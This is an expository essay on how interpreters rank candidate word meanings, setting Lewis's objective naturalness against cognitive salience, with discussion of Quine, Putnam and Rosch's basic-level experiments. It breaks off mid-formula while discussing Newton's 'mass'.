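# Human salience and objective naturalness in interpreting what speakers mean

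## Two ways to rank what a word could mean

Philosophers of language use "interpretation" to mean assigning meanings to a speaker's words. An *interpreter* is anyone or anything that does this, such as a listener, a translator, or a computer program that turns a written request into an action. The interpreter's evidence is usage, which includes what speakers say and in what circumstances, which sentences they accept or reject, and how they act afterwards. A *candidate meaning* is a property or thing that a word could stand for, given how people use it. Most words have several, so to choose among them the interpreter needs a *ranking*, an ordering of the candidates that usage alone doesn't provide.

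There are two main ways to rank the possible meanings of a word. One puts first the meanings that mark real divisions in the world, and the other puts first those that human minds find easy to notice and name. The two rankings give the same result for many words. Where they differ, an interpreter that understood the world better than the speakers did might misinterpret them by assigning a meaning that only its own better theory would suggest.

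### What usage leaves open

W. V. O. Quine supplied the standard example. A linguist is living among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a local says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, so the word could mean any of these. Pointing does not separate them, since whoever points at one points at the others. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" would help only if the linguist already knew which local expression meant "same", and the linguist can make any of the rivals fit everything the locals say by adjusting the translation of "same". Quine drew a sceptical conclusion, the indeterminacy of translation. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says there is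 "no fact of the matter" about which translation is correct.

Quine still recommended "rabbit". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes his description of the maxim behind the linguist's choice, which is that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background. He granted that the maxim was psychologically plausible and very sensible, but insisted that the linguist was imposing it. So the example already contains a ranking of possible meanings, based on what people find easy to pick out.

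Robert Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes a recipe for turning any sensible interpretation into a crazy one. It uses a permutation φ, a rule that shuffles objects. Suppose φ swaps a certain puffin with a small furry creature orbiting Alpha Centauri and leaves everything else alone. Now let "that puffin" refer to the creature, and let "is white" apply to a thing x just when φ(x) is white. Since φ(the creature) is the puffin, the two changes cancel, and "That puffin is white" is still true just when the puffin is white. With matching changes to the rest of the vocabulary, every sentence keeps the conditions under which it is true, although the words refer to the wrong things.

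*Fit* is how well an assignment of meanings agrees with what speakers say and do. David Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, gave a precise version of it for thoughts, where the same trouble arises. He described a person's mind by two functions over possible worlds (complete ways things could be): C gives each world a probability, and V says how desirable it is. The pair fits the person if, after any evidence E, the person does something that C and V rate at least as high as any alternative. Sort the worlds into classes K whose members are alike in the person's evidence and behaviour. The expected value of an act B after evidence E is then

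Σ C(K)·v(K) / Σ C(K),

where both sums run over the classes in which E and B hold, and v(K) is the average of V within K, weighted by C. Only totals and averages for whole classes appear in the formula. Inside a class one can swap the values of C and V between worlds at will, until an ordinary cautious person comes out as expecting, or wanting, horrors wherever nobody has looked. Fit stays exactly the same. Lewis admitted that the picture was badly oversimplified, and conjectured that a fuller one would leave the same gap.

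### Eligibility and reference magnets

Lewis filled the gap with a second quantity, *eligibility*, which is how good a candidate is as a meaning, apart from fit. The best interpretation balances eligibility against fit. Williams (2005) summarises the proposal in *Eligibility and Inscrutability* as saying that some interpretations are better than others, even though they fit the data no better, because they use more natural properties.

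The invented colour *grue* shows how the balance works. A thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it before then. Everything that people observed and correctly called green before t is also grue, so the record up to t fits both meanings. Lewis counted grue as less eligible than green, so "green" means green. Philosophers can still mean grue by "grue", because what they say about it would fit badly with any more ordinary colour. Lewis treated a puzzle about arithmetic in the same way. "Quaddition" gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and the answer 5 for large ones, so a person who has only ever added small numbers has done nothing to rule it out. On Lewis's account, that person means addition by default and would have to do something special to mean quaddition.

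A candidate that wins such ties is a *reference magnet*. Suppose two interpretations explain usage equally well and differ only in whether a word stands for a or for b. On Williams's definition, a is a magnet if the word in fact refers to a and ties of that kind always break the same way. His example is Newton's word "mass". What Newton said fits both rest mass and relativistic mass, which also counts energy of motion. The philosopher Hartry Field concluded that the word was indeterminate between them. Williams observes that people who now use "mass" for rest mass will want to say that Newton was talking about rest mass all along. If they are right, something other than usage broke the tie. The definition doesn't specify what that is, and it could be the structure of the world or the habits of human minds.

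### Objective naturalness

Lewis counted any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous, so any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Properties in this sense cannot explain why two electrons are alike and an electron and a spoon are not. To explain that, Lewis singled out a small group of *perfectly natural* properties. Things that share one of them really resemble each other, and these properties bear on what things can cause. Ideally, they are just enough to describe the world completely. Lewis expected physicists to find them, and *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) gives mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks as likely examples.

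Everything else is natural to some lesser degree, depending on how long a definition it takes to get there from the elite. Williams spells this out. Imagine a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, with the usual logical vocabulary added. The degree of naturalness of a property P is

N(P) = the length of the shortest formula φ such that, necessarily, a thing has P if and only if it satisfies φ.

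A toy measure of length counts the connectives in a property's definition, such as "and", "or" and "not". A lower score means a more natural property. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0 and having both scores 1. Being electrically charged and not part of a fish, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, scores 2 plus the number of connectives needed to define a fish.

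It is hard to say what defining a fish would take. Theodore Sider objected that many properties of interest, including greenness and grueness, may have only infinite definitions in terms of physics, so ranking them by definition length would leave them tied. Williams admits he has no idea what a microphysical definition of shoes, string or sealing wax would look like. Lewis remarked that the chains of definition for cats, pencils and puddles are long, and that those for utterly miscellaneous classes are far longer. These difficulties are a reason to treat definition length as a rough guide, as philosophers who accept naturalness generally do.

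"Objective" here means that if green is more natural than grue, it would still have been so had human interests been quite different or had intelligent life never existed. Some philosophers think no such ranking exists. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne suggest making that dispute tractable by asking how many of the jobs Lewis gave to naturalness a single ranking of properties could do. Those jobs include roles in his accounts of resemblance, laws of nature and meaning.

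### Cognitive salience

*Cognitive salience* is the ease with which human minds notice, learn, remember and name a category. Like naturalness, it comes in degrees. People usually call a chair a "chair" rather than "furniture" or a "kitchen chair", and psychologists have studied this preference for the middle level of generality. Unlike naturalness, salience depends on facts about people, who would rank categories differently if they had different senses or needs.

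The two rankings often give the same result. Lewis compared his cat Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is more natural because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his boundary but not at the chunk's. He is also clearly more salient, since people notice a cat more easily than a cat-shaped region of carpet and air.

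In other cases the two rankings differ. People have had words for sticks, stones and stars for a very long time, and for quark flavour only recently, though quark flavour is far closer to the top of Lewis's list. The Stanford entry ranks *being composed entirely of carbon dioxide molecules* above *being a cappuccino*, but few people would rank them that way by what they notice. The rabbit, the most famous example in the subject, may be another such case. Lewis conceded in a footnote that rabbit-stages and undetached rabbit-parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, whereas Quine's maxim about whole moving objects, which appeals to salience, clearly favours the rabbit.

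Salience has no formula like the one for N(P), but one could keep that formula and change the language in which the definitions are written. Williams considers this idea, which he calls "parochial eligibility", using English as the test case. The definitions of shoes and string then become short, but he asks why the language should be English rather than French or Mandarin. A ranking by human salience would need something more widely shared than the vocabulary of one language.

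Either ranking also has to cover whole interpretations, which assign meanings to many words at once. Williams imagines three interpretations of a language with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human". The first could do better than the second on two of the words, the second better than the third on two, and the third better than the first on two, so none is best overall. Adding up definition lengths avoids this cycle, but only ranking the candidates for each word does not, whether the ranking is by salience or naturalness.

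### The railing and the bench

After a cold night, someone writes, "The metal railing is colder than the wooden bench." Both have been outside for hours and are the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. The sentence is false if "colder" means *lower in temperature*, but true if it means *colder to the touch*.

Most of what people say about cold fits both readings. Ice, for example, is colder than tea whether "cold" is about touch or temperature. The two readings can give different results when objects are made of different materials. People call the railing colder, which counts in favour of touch, but some of them may take it back after seeing a thermometer, which counts in favour of temperature.

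Temperature is the physically simpler candidate. In discussing what causes butter to melt in a hot skillet, Lewis counted *containing rapidly moving molecules* as a fairly natural property and *containing whatever phenomenon occupies the role of heat* as a very unnatural one, since all sorts of phenomena could occupy that role. He was not writing about the word "cold", but a definition of *colder to the touch* has to mention human skin and its sensations, so it will be long. *Colder to the touch* is plausibly the more salient candidate, because people feel the cold of a railing directly and need an instrument or a physics lesson to learn that the bench is no warmer.

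Lewis's principle of charity credits people with the beliefs that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life, including mistaken beliefs when circumstances have misled them. An interpreter who follows it therefore can't just choose whichever reading makes the speaker right. Touching cold metal could mislead someone in this way, so perhaps the writer meant temperature and made an understandable error.

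### What makes meaning and what is evidence of it

A thermometer reading is good evidence of how cold the air is, but it doesn't make the air cold. Similarly, what makes a word mean what it does is a different question from what would be good evidence of its meaning. The first question belongs to *metasemantics*, Williams's (2007) term for inquiry into the nature of semantic facts. The second is the question a field linguist faces. People often confuse the two, and a ranking of possible meanings may answer one but not the other.

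Lewis was answering the question of what gives a word its meaning. In his view, naturalness is part of what it is for a property to be the content of a thought. He warned against reading this as a report of a psychological tendency to think about natural properties, or as advice to presume such a tendency without evidence. Even if he was right, nobody yet has the finished physics that would list the perfectly natural properties, so people who understand one another must be using some other guide, which could be salience. Alternatively, conventions alone might give words their meanings. For example, people say "colder" of things that feel colder and expect others to do the same. Salience would then play no part in giving words their meanings, but it would still be useful evidence of which conventions a human community is likely to have.

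Wolfgang Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, doubts that Lewis held the simple magnet view, and uses an invented word to show what is strange about letting something speakers cannot detect determine meaning. He defines "poiu" as applying to anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness affects meaning in a way speakers cannot detect, "poiu" might actually mean *member of the Bush administration*, a far more natural class, without anyone knowing. A defender of the magnet view can reply that an explicit definition is itself part of usage, and that the more natural meaning would fit it badly. This reply is weaker for words that people use without a definition, as most people use "colder".

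Philosophers hold four views about how to rank the possible meanings of a word. Some think the ranking depends on the structure of the world, so that when several candidates fit the word's use equally well, it means the most natural one. Others think it depends on human categories, so that people mean the candidate they most readily notice and name. A third view is that it depends on the individual speaker's reasoning, as shown by how they would apply the word, correct their use of it and defend it. Finally, some hold that the choice between naturalness and salience seldom matters, because the divisions people find salient are largely the ones that exist in the world.

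## The categories people prefer: basic levels and typical members

People prefer to name things using categories at a middle level of generality, such as "chair". Psychologists call this the *basic level*, the more general level ("furniture") *superordinate*, and the more specific level ("kitchen chair") *subordinate*. An interpreter who ranks candidate meanings by cognitive salience would put basic-level categories near the top, so it matters which categories these are and whether they are the same for everyone.

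Much of what psychologists know about which categories people prefer comes from Eleanor Rosch and her group at Berkeley in the 1970s. Rosch thought that categories had to follow the way features cluster in the world. For example, feathered animals usually have wings, and furry ones rarely do. Many psychologists and anthropologists at the time instead treated a culture's categories as arbitrary divisions of a continuous world, which children learn to apply.

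### Twelve experiments with everyday objects

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) studied nine groups of things: musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing, furniture, vehicles, trees, fish and birds. Each group had one superordinate name, three names the researchers guessed were basic, and six subordinate names, for 90 names in all.

In the first experiment, 200 students each had a minute and a half per name to list every attribute they could think of for nine names. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted only if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. No attributes remained for furniture in general. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged seven each, and more specific kinds of them averaged 7.8. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to the list for "chair", which included legs, a seat, a back and holding people.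 Two other people described 20 actual examples of each of nine kinds of object, and every attribute on the corrected lists turned up again, so the lists were not just a product of how people remember words. Many of the attributes at the level of "chair" are parts, and *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) argued that parts have a special role in determining which level is basic.

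In the second experiment, students described body movements instead of attributes, detailing muscle by muscle what they do when they use an object. A movement counted if at least four students listed it for the same body part at the same point in the sequence. People share almost no movements for tools in general, but about 19 for a hammer, a saw or a screwdriver.

Two experiments measured similarity by shape rather than through language. The researchers traced the outlines of 64 pictures, scaled them to the same size and laid them over one another. In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects from the same basic-level category, such as two shirts, overlapped more than objects that shared only a superordinate category, such as a shirt and a shoe. The researchers also drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from one basic-level category, students named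 25 of the 32 averages correctly. They could recognise averages of two different kinds of furniture or clothing only when one of the original objects was still visible.

Three experiments tested recognition. In one, students had a fifth of a second to find a picture behind a mask of coloured shapes. In another, they decided whether two pictures were identical. Students did better on both tasks if they heard "chair" beforehand, but hearing "furniture" didn't help. In the third, students heard a name and then confirmed as fast as they could that it fitted a picture. The table gives results from several of the twelve experiments.

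| Measure | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes in common, furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Movements in common, tools | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Hidden pictures found after hearing the name | 69% | 90% | 88% |
| Time to confirm that a name fits a picture | 591 ms | 535 ms | 659 ms |
| Categories with a settled sign in American Sign Language | 33% | 90% | 8% |

In the first three rows, "kitchen chair" does about as well as "chair", so these rows explain why people prefer "chair" to "furniture" but not why they prefer it to "kitchen chair". The specific name is clearly worse only in the last two rows. The sign-language figures come from interviews with four fluent signers and leave out trees, fish and birds. They show which names a language can most easily do without.

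Children's sorting follows the same pattern. When three-year-olds were asked which two of three pictures showed the same kind of thing, they were right 99% of the time if the pair was, say, two cats. If the pair was a cat and a fish and the odd one out was a vehicle, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They could name the basic-level category in only 65% of cases, so they weren't simply matching words. In a harder test with 16 pictures, nearly all of the five- and six-year-olds whose pictures could be sorted into basic-level groups sorted them that way, but only half of those whose pictures had to be sorted into superordinate groups succeeded.

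The naming experiment bears most directly on interpretation. Students wrote names under pictures of all 54 subordinate objects. Some had packets in which "furniture" would have been enough to single out the chair, and others had packets in which only "kitchen chair" would do. Whichever packet they had, students nearly always wrote basic-level names (1,595 of about 1,620), and a separate test showed that other students from the same classes knew nearly all the alternatives. Someone who writes "chair" may therefore have a particular kind in mind, and an interpreter who concludes that any chair will do may be reading too much into the word. However, nobody in this experiment had to act on the names, and people who need a listener to fetch the right chair might well be more specific.

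### The surprise about plants and animals

Rosch and colleagues expected oak, trout and sparrow to be basic categories, but for their students the basic level was tree, fish and bird. The researchers had based their expectation on the work of the anthropologist Brent Berlin, who argued from fieldwork on plant names that the natural groupings are at the level of the genus, such as oak or maple, and that languages name these first. The students listed 14 attributes for birds in general and only two more, on average, for sparrows, eagles and cardinals. The results for movements and names followed the same pattern.

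Rosch and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that Berlin was wrong about the groupings. Across all the species of North America, oaks and maples overlap in the shape of the tree, the leaf and the seed, so neither genus has a distinct set of features. Berlin replied that people who name plants for themselves live in one place and meet only a few species of each genus, and that those few are easy to tell apart. The other explanation was that city students didn't know enough about nature. They confused oaks with maples and made mistakes with all the fish. English also has many old one-word names for kinds of tree, fish and bird, and nothing comparable for kinds of chair or shirt, which suggests that English speakers once paid more attention to plants and animals.

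The researchers leaned towards the second explanation. It works less well for birds, since students told the three kinds apart without error and still almost always wrote "bird". To make *sparrow* a basic category, a person probably has to know many things that are true of sparrows and not of other birds, since recognising a sparrow is evidently not enough.

### Typical members

Salience also varies among the members of a single category. People readily agree that a chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone, and psychologists describe the chair as having higher *typicality*. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested an explanation from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He had suggested that the things a word applies to may have no single feature in common but be linked like members of a family, each sharing some features with some of the others.

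They took six superordinate categories with 20 members each, for which they already had typicality ratings, and asked 400 students to list the members' attributes. An attribute's weight was the number of members that had it, and a member's score was the sum of its attributes' weights. For example, one of their later experiments used letter strings, and a category had the members JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS. No letter is in all six. M and Q are in five each, so they weigh 5, while J is in one and weighs 1. JXPHM scores 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, and PHMQB, in the middle of the family, scores 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 4 = 21.

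For the real categories, the correlation between this score and rated typicality ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. No category had more than one attribute that all 20 members shared, but the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis thought people feel certain that all vehicles share some essence, even when they can't say what it is, because the examples that come to mind first do have a lot in common. Typical members also have less in common with neighbouring categories. The more typical a car, the fewer attributes it shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (a correlation of −0.86).

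Correlations don't show whether typicality or overlap comes first. The experimenters could control the overlap among the letter strings, which nobody had seen before. Students learned to sort scrambled strings into two categories. They made about half as many errors on the central strings as on the outlying ones (2.8 versus 5.5), classified them faster after practice, and rated them as better examples. When every string overlapped equally with the rest, these differences disappeared.

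Typicality affects what people take a sentence to be about. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch gave the example of a sentence about twenty or so birds perching on telephone wires and twittering. The sentence still makes sense if "sparrows" replaces "birds", but "turkeys" makes it absurd. An interpreter who knows which members are typical can often work out what a speaker has in mind, but typicality is less help in finding the limits of a word. Lifts were the least typical of the 20 vehicles in the study, and a meaning of "vehicle" that includes them has the same typical members as one that leaves them out. Rosch reported that people agree on how typical things are even in categories whose boundaries they dispute. She also warned against treating "the prototype" as an object in the mind, because the experiments had measured only judgements of how good an example something is.

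### From cue validity to category utility

Rosch explained both the basic level and typicality by two principles. The first is *cognitive economy*. People want to get as much information as possible from a category for as little effort as possible, so they need distinctions fine enough to predict things from, but few enough to keep track of. The second is *perceived world structure*. The features people perceive come in clusters, so some categories predict far more than others. Which features these are depends on who is perceiving; a dog would sort the world partly by smells that people cannot detect. Rosch at first thought attributes were simply present in the world, but she came to doubt this when she looked at the attributes her students had listed. "Seat" hardly makes sense as a feature to someone who doesn't yet know what a chair is, and a piano is "large" only for a piece of furniture.

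Rosch and colleagues turned the principles into a measurement using *cue validity*, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature, or P(category | feature). If most winged things are birds, wings have high cue validity for *bird*. But every bird is also an animal, so wings have at least as high a cue validity for *animal*. The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that the same holds for any category inside a larger one. The most general category therefore always scores at least as high as the rest, so cue validity can't single out the basic level that people prefer.

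The researchers had anticipated this objection in a footnote to their 1976 paper. They added up the cue validities of all of a category's attributes, and they pointed out that this total is not a probability and can exceed 1. The total can fall as a category grows, but only because *furniture* has fewer common attributes to add up than *chair*. If the list of attributes is fixed, the objection still holds. The result therefore depends on the rule for which attributes belong to a category, and cue validity does not supply that rule.

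Turning the probability round doesn't help. P(feature | category) tends to be highest for the narrowest categories, because a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, derived a measure that balances the two, which they had first presented in Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*. Suppose you have to guess whether an object you haven't seen has a feature f, and you guess "yes" as often as f occurs, which is roughly how people behave in experiments of this kind. You will correctly guess that it has f with probability P(f) × P(f). If you know that the object belongs to a category C, this rises or falls to P(f | C)². *Category utility* is the total gain over all features, multiplied by how often objects belong to C:

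CU(C) = P(C) × Σ [P(f | C)² − P(f)²]

This example uses a world of eight objects: two kitchen chairs, two living-room chairs, two kitchen tables and two dining tables. All eight share one feature, only the chairs share a second, only the tables share a third, and each of the four kinds has one feature of its own. Only the presence of a feature counts, not its absence. The last two columns show P(f | C)² − P(f)² for each feature, followed by the totals.

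| Feature | P(f) | Chair | Kitchen chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all eight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks chairs | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Marks tables | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Marks kitchen chairs | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.9375 |
| Marks living-room chairs | 0.25 | 0.1875 | −0.0625 |
| Marks kitchen tables | 0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Marks dining tables | 0.25 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| Sum | | 0.75 | 1.25 |
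| P(C) | | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Category utility** | | **0.375** | **0.3125** |

The utility of *furniture* is 0, because everything in this world is furniture and learning that an object is furniture adds no information. Learning that an object is a kitchen chair is more informative than learning that it is a chair (1.25 against 0.75), but *kitchen chair* applies half as often, so *chair* has the higher utility.

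Category utility provides a formula for salience, as definition length does for Lewis's naturalness, and it applies to odd categories as well as ordinary ones. A category of the two kitchen chairs and the two dining tables is as large as *chair*, but its utility is only 0.125. This result depends on the list of features, and the odd category would have a much higher utility if the list included a feature that exactly those four objects shared. Using the formula therefore means assuming that people notice some features and not others.

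Corter and Gluck tested the measure on the fruit, furniture and musical instruments from the 1976 study, using Tversky and Hemenway's published attribute lists. In all nine cases the basic-level category had a higher utility than the categories above and below it. It was guaranteed to score higher than the superordinate category, which was the whole population and so had to score 0. When they added an invented second superordinate category of the same size with entirely different features, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases, and *fruit* scored higher than *apple*, *peach* and *grapes*. Similarly, adding eight more objects with a matching structure and no shared features to the eight-object world raises *furniture* to 0.4375 but *chair* to only 0.406. Corter and Gluck thought the invented categories were unrealistically different from the real ones, and when they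 let the two superordinate categories share a couple of features, *apple* and *peach* again scored higher than *fruit*. So the measure predicts the basic level fairly well, provided one has a sensible idea of what else people might be comparing things with.

Its other support comes from an experiment with made-up objects. In English, basic-level words also tend to be short, common and learned early, and any of these might explain why people prefer them. Murphy and Edward Smith avoided this problem by teaching students names, at three levels, for drawings of imaginary tools. Students confirmed the middle-level names fastest, and category utility was also highest at that level. The arrangement of features is therefore enough to produce a basic level, even if familiar words strengthen it. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) refines the idea. It proposes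 that people learn the categories that have the most mutual information with the features they experience, so that knowing the category removes as much uncertainty about the features as possible. Corter and Gluck had already shown that a closely related measure ranks categories almost exactly as category utility does.

### Whose salience?

One participant in the 1976 study had been an aeroplane mechanic. Most people listed a few attributes for aeroplanes, but he listed a great many, and they differed between types of plane. He pictured planes from underneath, with their engines, rather than from the side. For him, *aeroplane* was too general to be the only basic category.

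In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) followed this up by studying dog experts and birdwatchers with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as the novices for the other group's animals, so differences between the groups in age or general knowledge could not explain the results. In the first experiment, 12 people from each group listed features for *animal*, *bird*, *dog* and several species and breeds. A feature counted as new only if the person hadn't already listed it at a more general level. Outside their own field, people listed many more new features for *bird* or *dog* than for a particular species or breed. In their own field, they listed almost as many for *robin* or *beagle* as for *bird* or *dog*.

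Category utility predicts a shift of this sort. In the eight-object world, suppose that someone knows two distinguishing features for each of the four kinds instead of one. *Chair* and *kitchen chair* then both score 0.5. With three features for each kind, *kitchen chair* scores 0.6875 and *chair* scores 0.625. The objects are the same in each case, so the shift comes only from what the person knows about them.

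The experts' naming changed too, more for birdwatchers than for dog experts. When they named pictures as quickly as they could, birdwatchers used names like "robin" for 74% of the birds, while dog experts named the breed for only 40% of the dogs. In the field they knew less about, the experts used the specific name 21% of the time. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the two groups differed because the purpose of birdwatching is to identify species, whereas dog experts spend their time training, grooming and breeding one or two breeds. So what people do with a category matters as well as how much they know about it. In a third experiment, experts confirmed specific names as fast as basic ones. But experts could still use the general category. Dog experts said "dog" more often than not, and the mechanic could easily list what an ordinary person would say about planes.

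The evidence on culture is thinner. The contrast between Berkeley students and the people whose plant names Berlin studied agreed with the work on experts, but some of the difference could come from the methods, since Berlin relied mainly on how languages name plants and Rosch on lists of attributes. Rosch and colleagues expected categories to vary between cultures because environments and interests vary, but they thought people in every culture form the categories that are easiest to tell apart.

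This matters for anyone who wants to use salience to choose between meanings. If a linguist has heard an untranslated word only when a robin was nearby, its use so far fits both *bird* and *robin*. A linguist from a city who goes by what seems obvious will choose *bird*. If the speakers know birds as well as Tanaka and Taylor's birdwatchers do, *robin* is the better guess. The linguist should therefore rank meanings by what is salient to the speakers rather than by what seems obvious to an outsider. But speakers of one language differ in the level they prefer, and a single speaker's preference can change within a day. Rosch noted that someone in a furniture shop surrounded by chairs will not think or talk about them simply as chairs.

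An interpreter could deal with this by applying the general principle to the features that the speaker knows and cares about. It would need to find out what those features are, which it could not do just by knowing a lot about the objects. If it knew three distinguishing features for every kind of chair and assumed that everyone else did too, it would expect people to mean *kitchen chair* when they meant *chair*.

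## The view that the world's structure sets the ranking

A ranking by salience varies with the speakers, so students from a city and experienced birdwatchers would have different rankings. David Lewis thought the ranking had to come from the things people talk about. His main reason was Hilary Putnam's argument that a theory could not be false if it passed every test scientists could ever devise. Lewis found this conclusion incredible.

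### Putnam's argument

A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed a series of murders, without knowing who that is. The name stands for the person who best fits the detective's theory, which works because the theory's other words already have meanings. As Lewis reconstructs the argument, Putnam supposes that all words get their meanings this way at once, so that they mean whatever makes the speakers' whole theory of the world true. Almost any consistent theory would then be true, provided the world contains enough things for its words to stand for.

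*Writing the Book of the World* (Sider 2011) gives the example of "Some pigs have wings", which is false as ordinarily understood but true if "pig" stands for hard-boiled eggs and "has wings" for edible things, since some hard-boiled eggs are edible. To make "Every pig is an animal" true as well, "animal" can stand for eggs. Each strange choice requires others, but it is always possible to make them. The general method is to start from an abstract model in which all the right sentences are true, pair each item in the model with a different real object, and let each word apply to the objects paired with the items it applied to in the model. Every sentence that was true in the model is then true of the real objects.

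The speakers could try to prevent this by adding "Words stand for natural properties" to their theory. Putnam answers that this is just more theory. Anyone who can reinterpret "pig" can also reinterpret "natural", and the new sentence will come out true along with the rest. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation has to assign natural properties, which is different from making a sentence about natural properties true. But speakers can't have created this requirement by agreement, because the words of the agreement would also need interpreting. Lewis concluded that what people say and think doesn't even determine how reference is fixed.

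So far this is no objection to salience, because people don't decide what to notice any more than they decide what is natural. An argument Lewis made in 1983 is more of a threat. One can't define the natural properties as the ones that feature in people's thoughts, he argued, because finding out which ones do requires interpreting the thoughts, and that already takes a ranking. Salience faces a similar problem. Call a thing a *chegg* if it is a chair before the year 3000 or an egg after it. The students who listed the attributes of chairs for Rosch were also listing the attributes of cheggs. Only someone who has already ruled out cheggs can take her experiments as evidence that chairs are salient. Salience might still rank *chair* above *furniture*, but it seems to need help in excluding scrambled meanings like *chegg*.

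### Why naturalness should matter to meaning

Even if something outside the speakers is needed, it isn't obvious why it should be naturalness. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, points out that on Lewis's view, what the ancient Romans' words referred to depended partly on mass, charge and whatever else physicists eventually discover, although no Roman had any idea of these things. One response is that scientists judge theories by their results, so if Lewis's theory gives the right meanings, we have simply discovered that physics plays this role.

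Sider offers a better answer, developed from a suggestion by Williams. Good explanations use categories that mark real divisions in the world. Some mathematical function maps past positions of the planets to past values of the Dow Jones index, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of the stock market or expect it to predict tomorrow's value. Suppose a teacher writes on a chalkboard that maiasaurs, a kind of dinosaur, travelled in herds of up to 10,000. Part of the explanation of why those marks are on the board is that some of the words refer to maiasaurs. A relation that connected the teacher's words to scrambled meanings would be as useless for explaining this as the planets' positions are for explaining share prices. So if reference explains anything, it does not connect words to scrambled meanings.

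This argument doesn't depend on a particular theory of how words get their reference. Some philosophers think a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, and Ruth Millikan thinks evolution selected the relation between words and things for what it achieves. Defenders of either view have to explain why the relation they describe isn't some scrambled variant. Sider gives the answer a biologist would give someone who claimed that children inherit "gruegenes", properties a creature has because of the make-up of the nearest pair of blue jeans.

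The argument works only if the reference of single words explains something that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not. Williams imagines two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy ranks meanings by naturalness. Cate ranks scrambled meanings first, using a permutation like the one that swapped the puffin with a creature near Alpha Centauri. They disagree about what nearly every word refers to but agree about when every sentence is true. If only whole sentences matter, the choice between their rankings is a convention, like which side of the road to drive on. Williams thinks Sandy's convention would still be better, just as always driving on the left is better than changing sides at midday. But that would only make Sandy's ranking more convenient, which is less than Lewis wanted.

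Sider also assumes that there are real divisions. He imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a plane and blue on the other, whose inhabitants divide it along a different, slanting plane and call the two parts "bred" and "rue". Everything they say is true, yet Sider thinks they are missing something. He finds it incredible that the difference between their categories and ours is only a fact about us. He admits that he is describing his own reaction rather than giving an argument, and that he wouldn't know how to convince someone who disagreed.

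### What an objective ranking makes possible

The advantages of Lewis's ranking are clearest when it is compared with one that Williams considers, which ranks meanings by the length of their definitions in English. Suppose French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". Then "vert" presumably means a slightly bluer colour, but the ranking based on English would favour interpreting it as green. Neither colour is much more natural than the other in terms of physics, so on Lewis's ranking French usage determines what "vert" means.

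Williams also imagines Ectoplasmians, who live in surroundings whose most important features have no English names. They could surely talk about those features. Lewis's ranking would apply to them as it does to us, because it starts from whatever properties are natural in their world. A ranking by human salience might not, since the Ectoplasmians might notice quite different things.

Another advantage is that the starting vocabulary does not include "refers" or "means". Lewis wanted to explain how meaning can exist in a physical world, and an explanation that relied on a list of English words would presuppose meaning. Salience is less obviously circular, but it depends partly on how easily people name a category, and naming is a kind of reference.

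Lewis had once accepted a more human standard himself. In 1975 he held that words mean what the best grammar of the language assigns to them, and that "best" depends on how we evaluate grammars. He was uneasy that this made meaning no more objective than our idea of a good grammar. He found a solution while working on laws of nature, which he took to be the generalisations in the true theory that best combines simplicity with information. Anyone can make a theory look simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to things only if the theory is true, and replacing the theory with "Something is F". To prevent this, Lewis required people to write theories in terms of perfectly natural properties before comparing their lengths.

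Williams points out that this requirement also leads to eligibility. A theory of a language has a line for each word that gives its meaning. Written in perfectly natural terms, that line is about as long as the definition of the meaning, so the simplest theory of a language assigns the most natural meanings. On this reading, Lewis was applying to linguistics the standard of simplicity he already applied to physics, so he didn't need a special principle about words.

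### What Newton meant by "mass"

An objective ranking can also make predictions about what people meant, and Newton's word "mass" is Williams's main example. If a body has rest mass m and moves at speed v, its relativistic mass is

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

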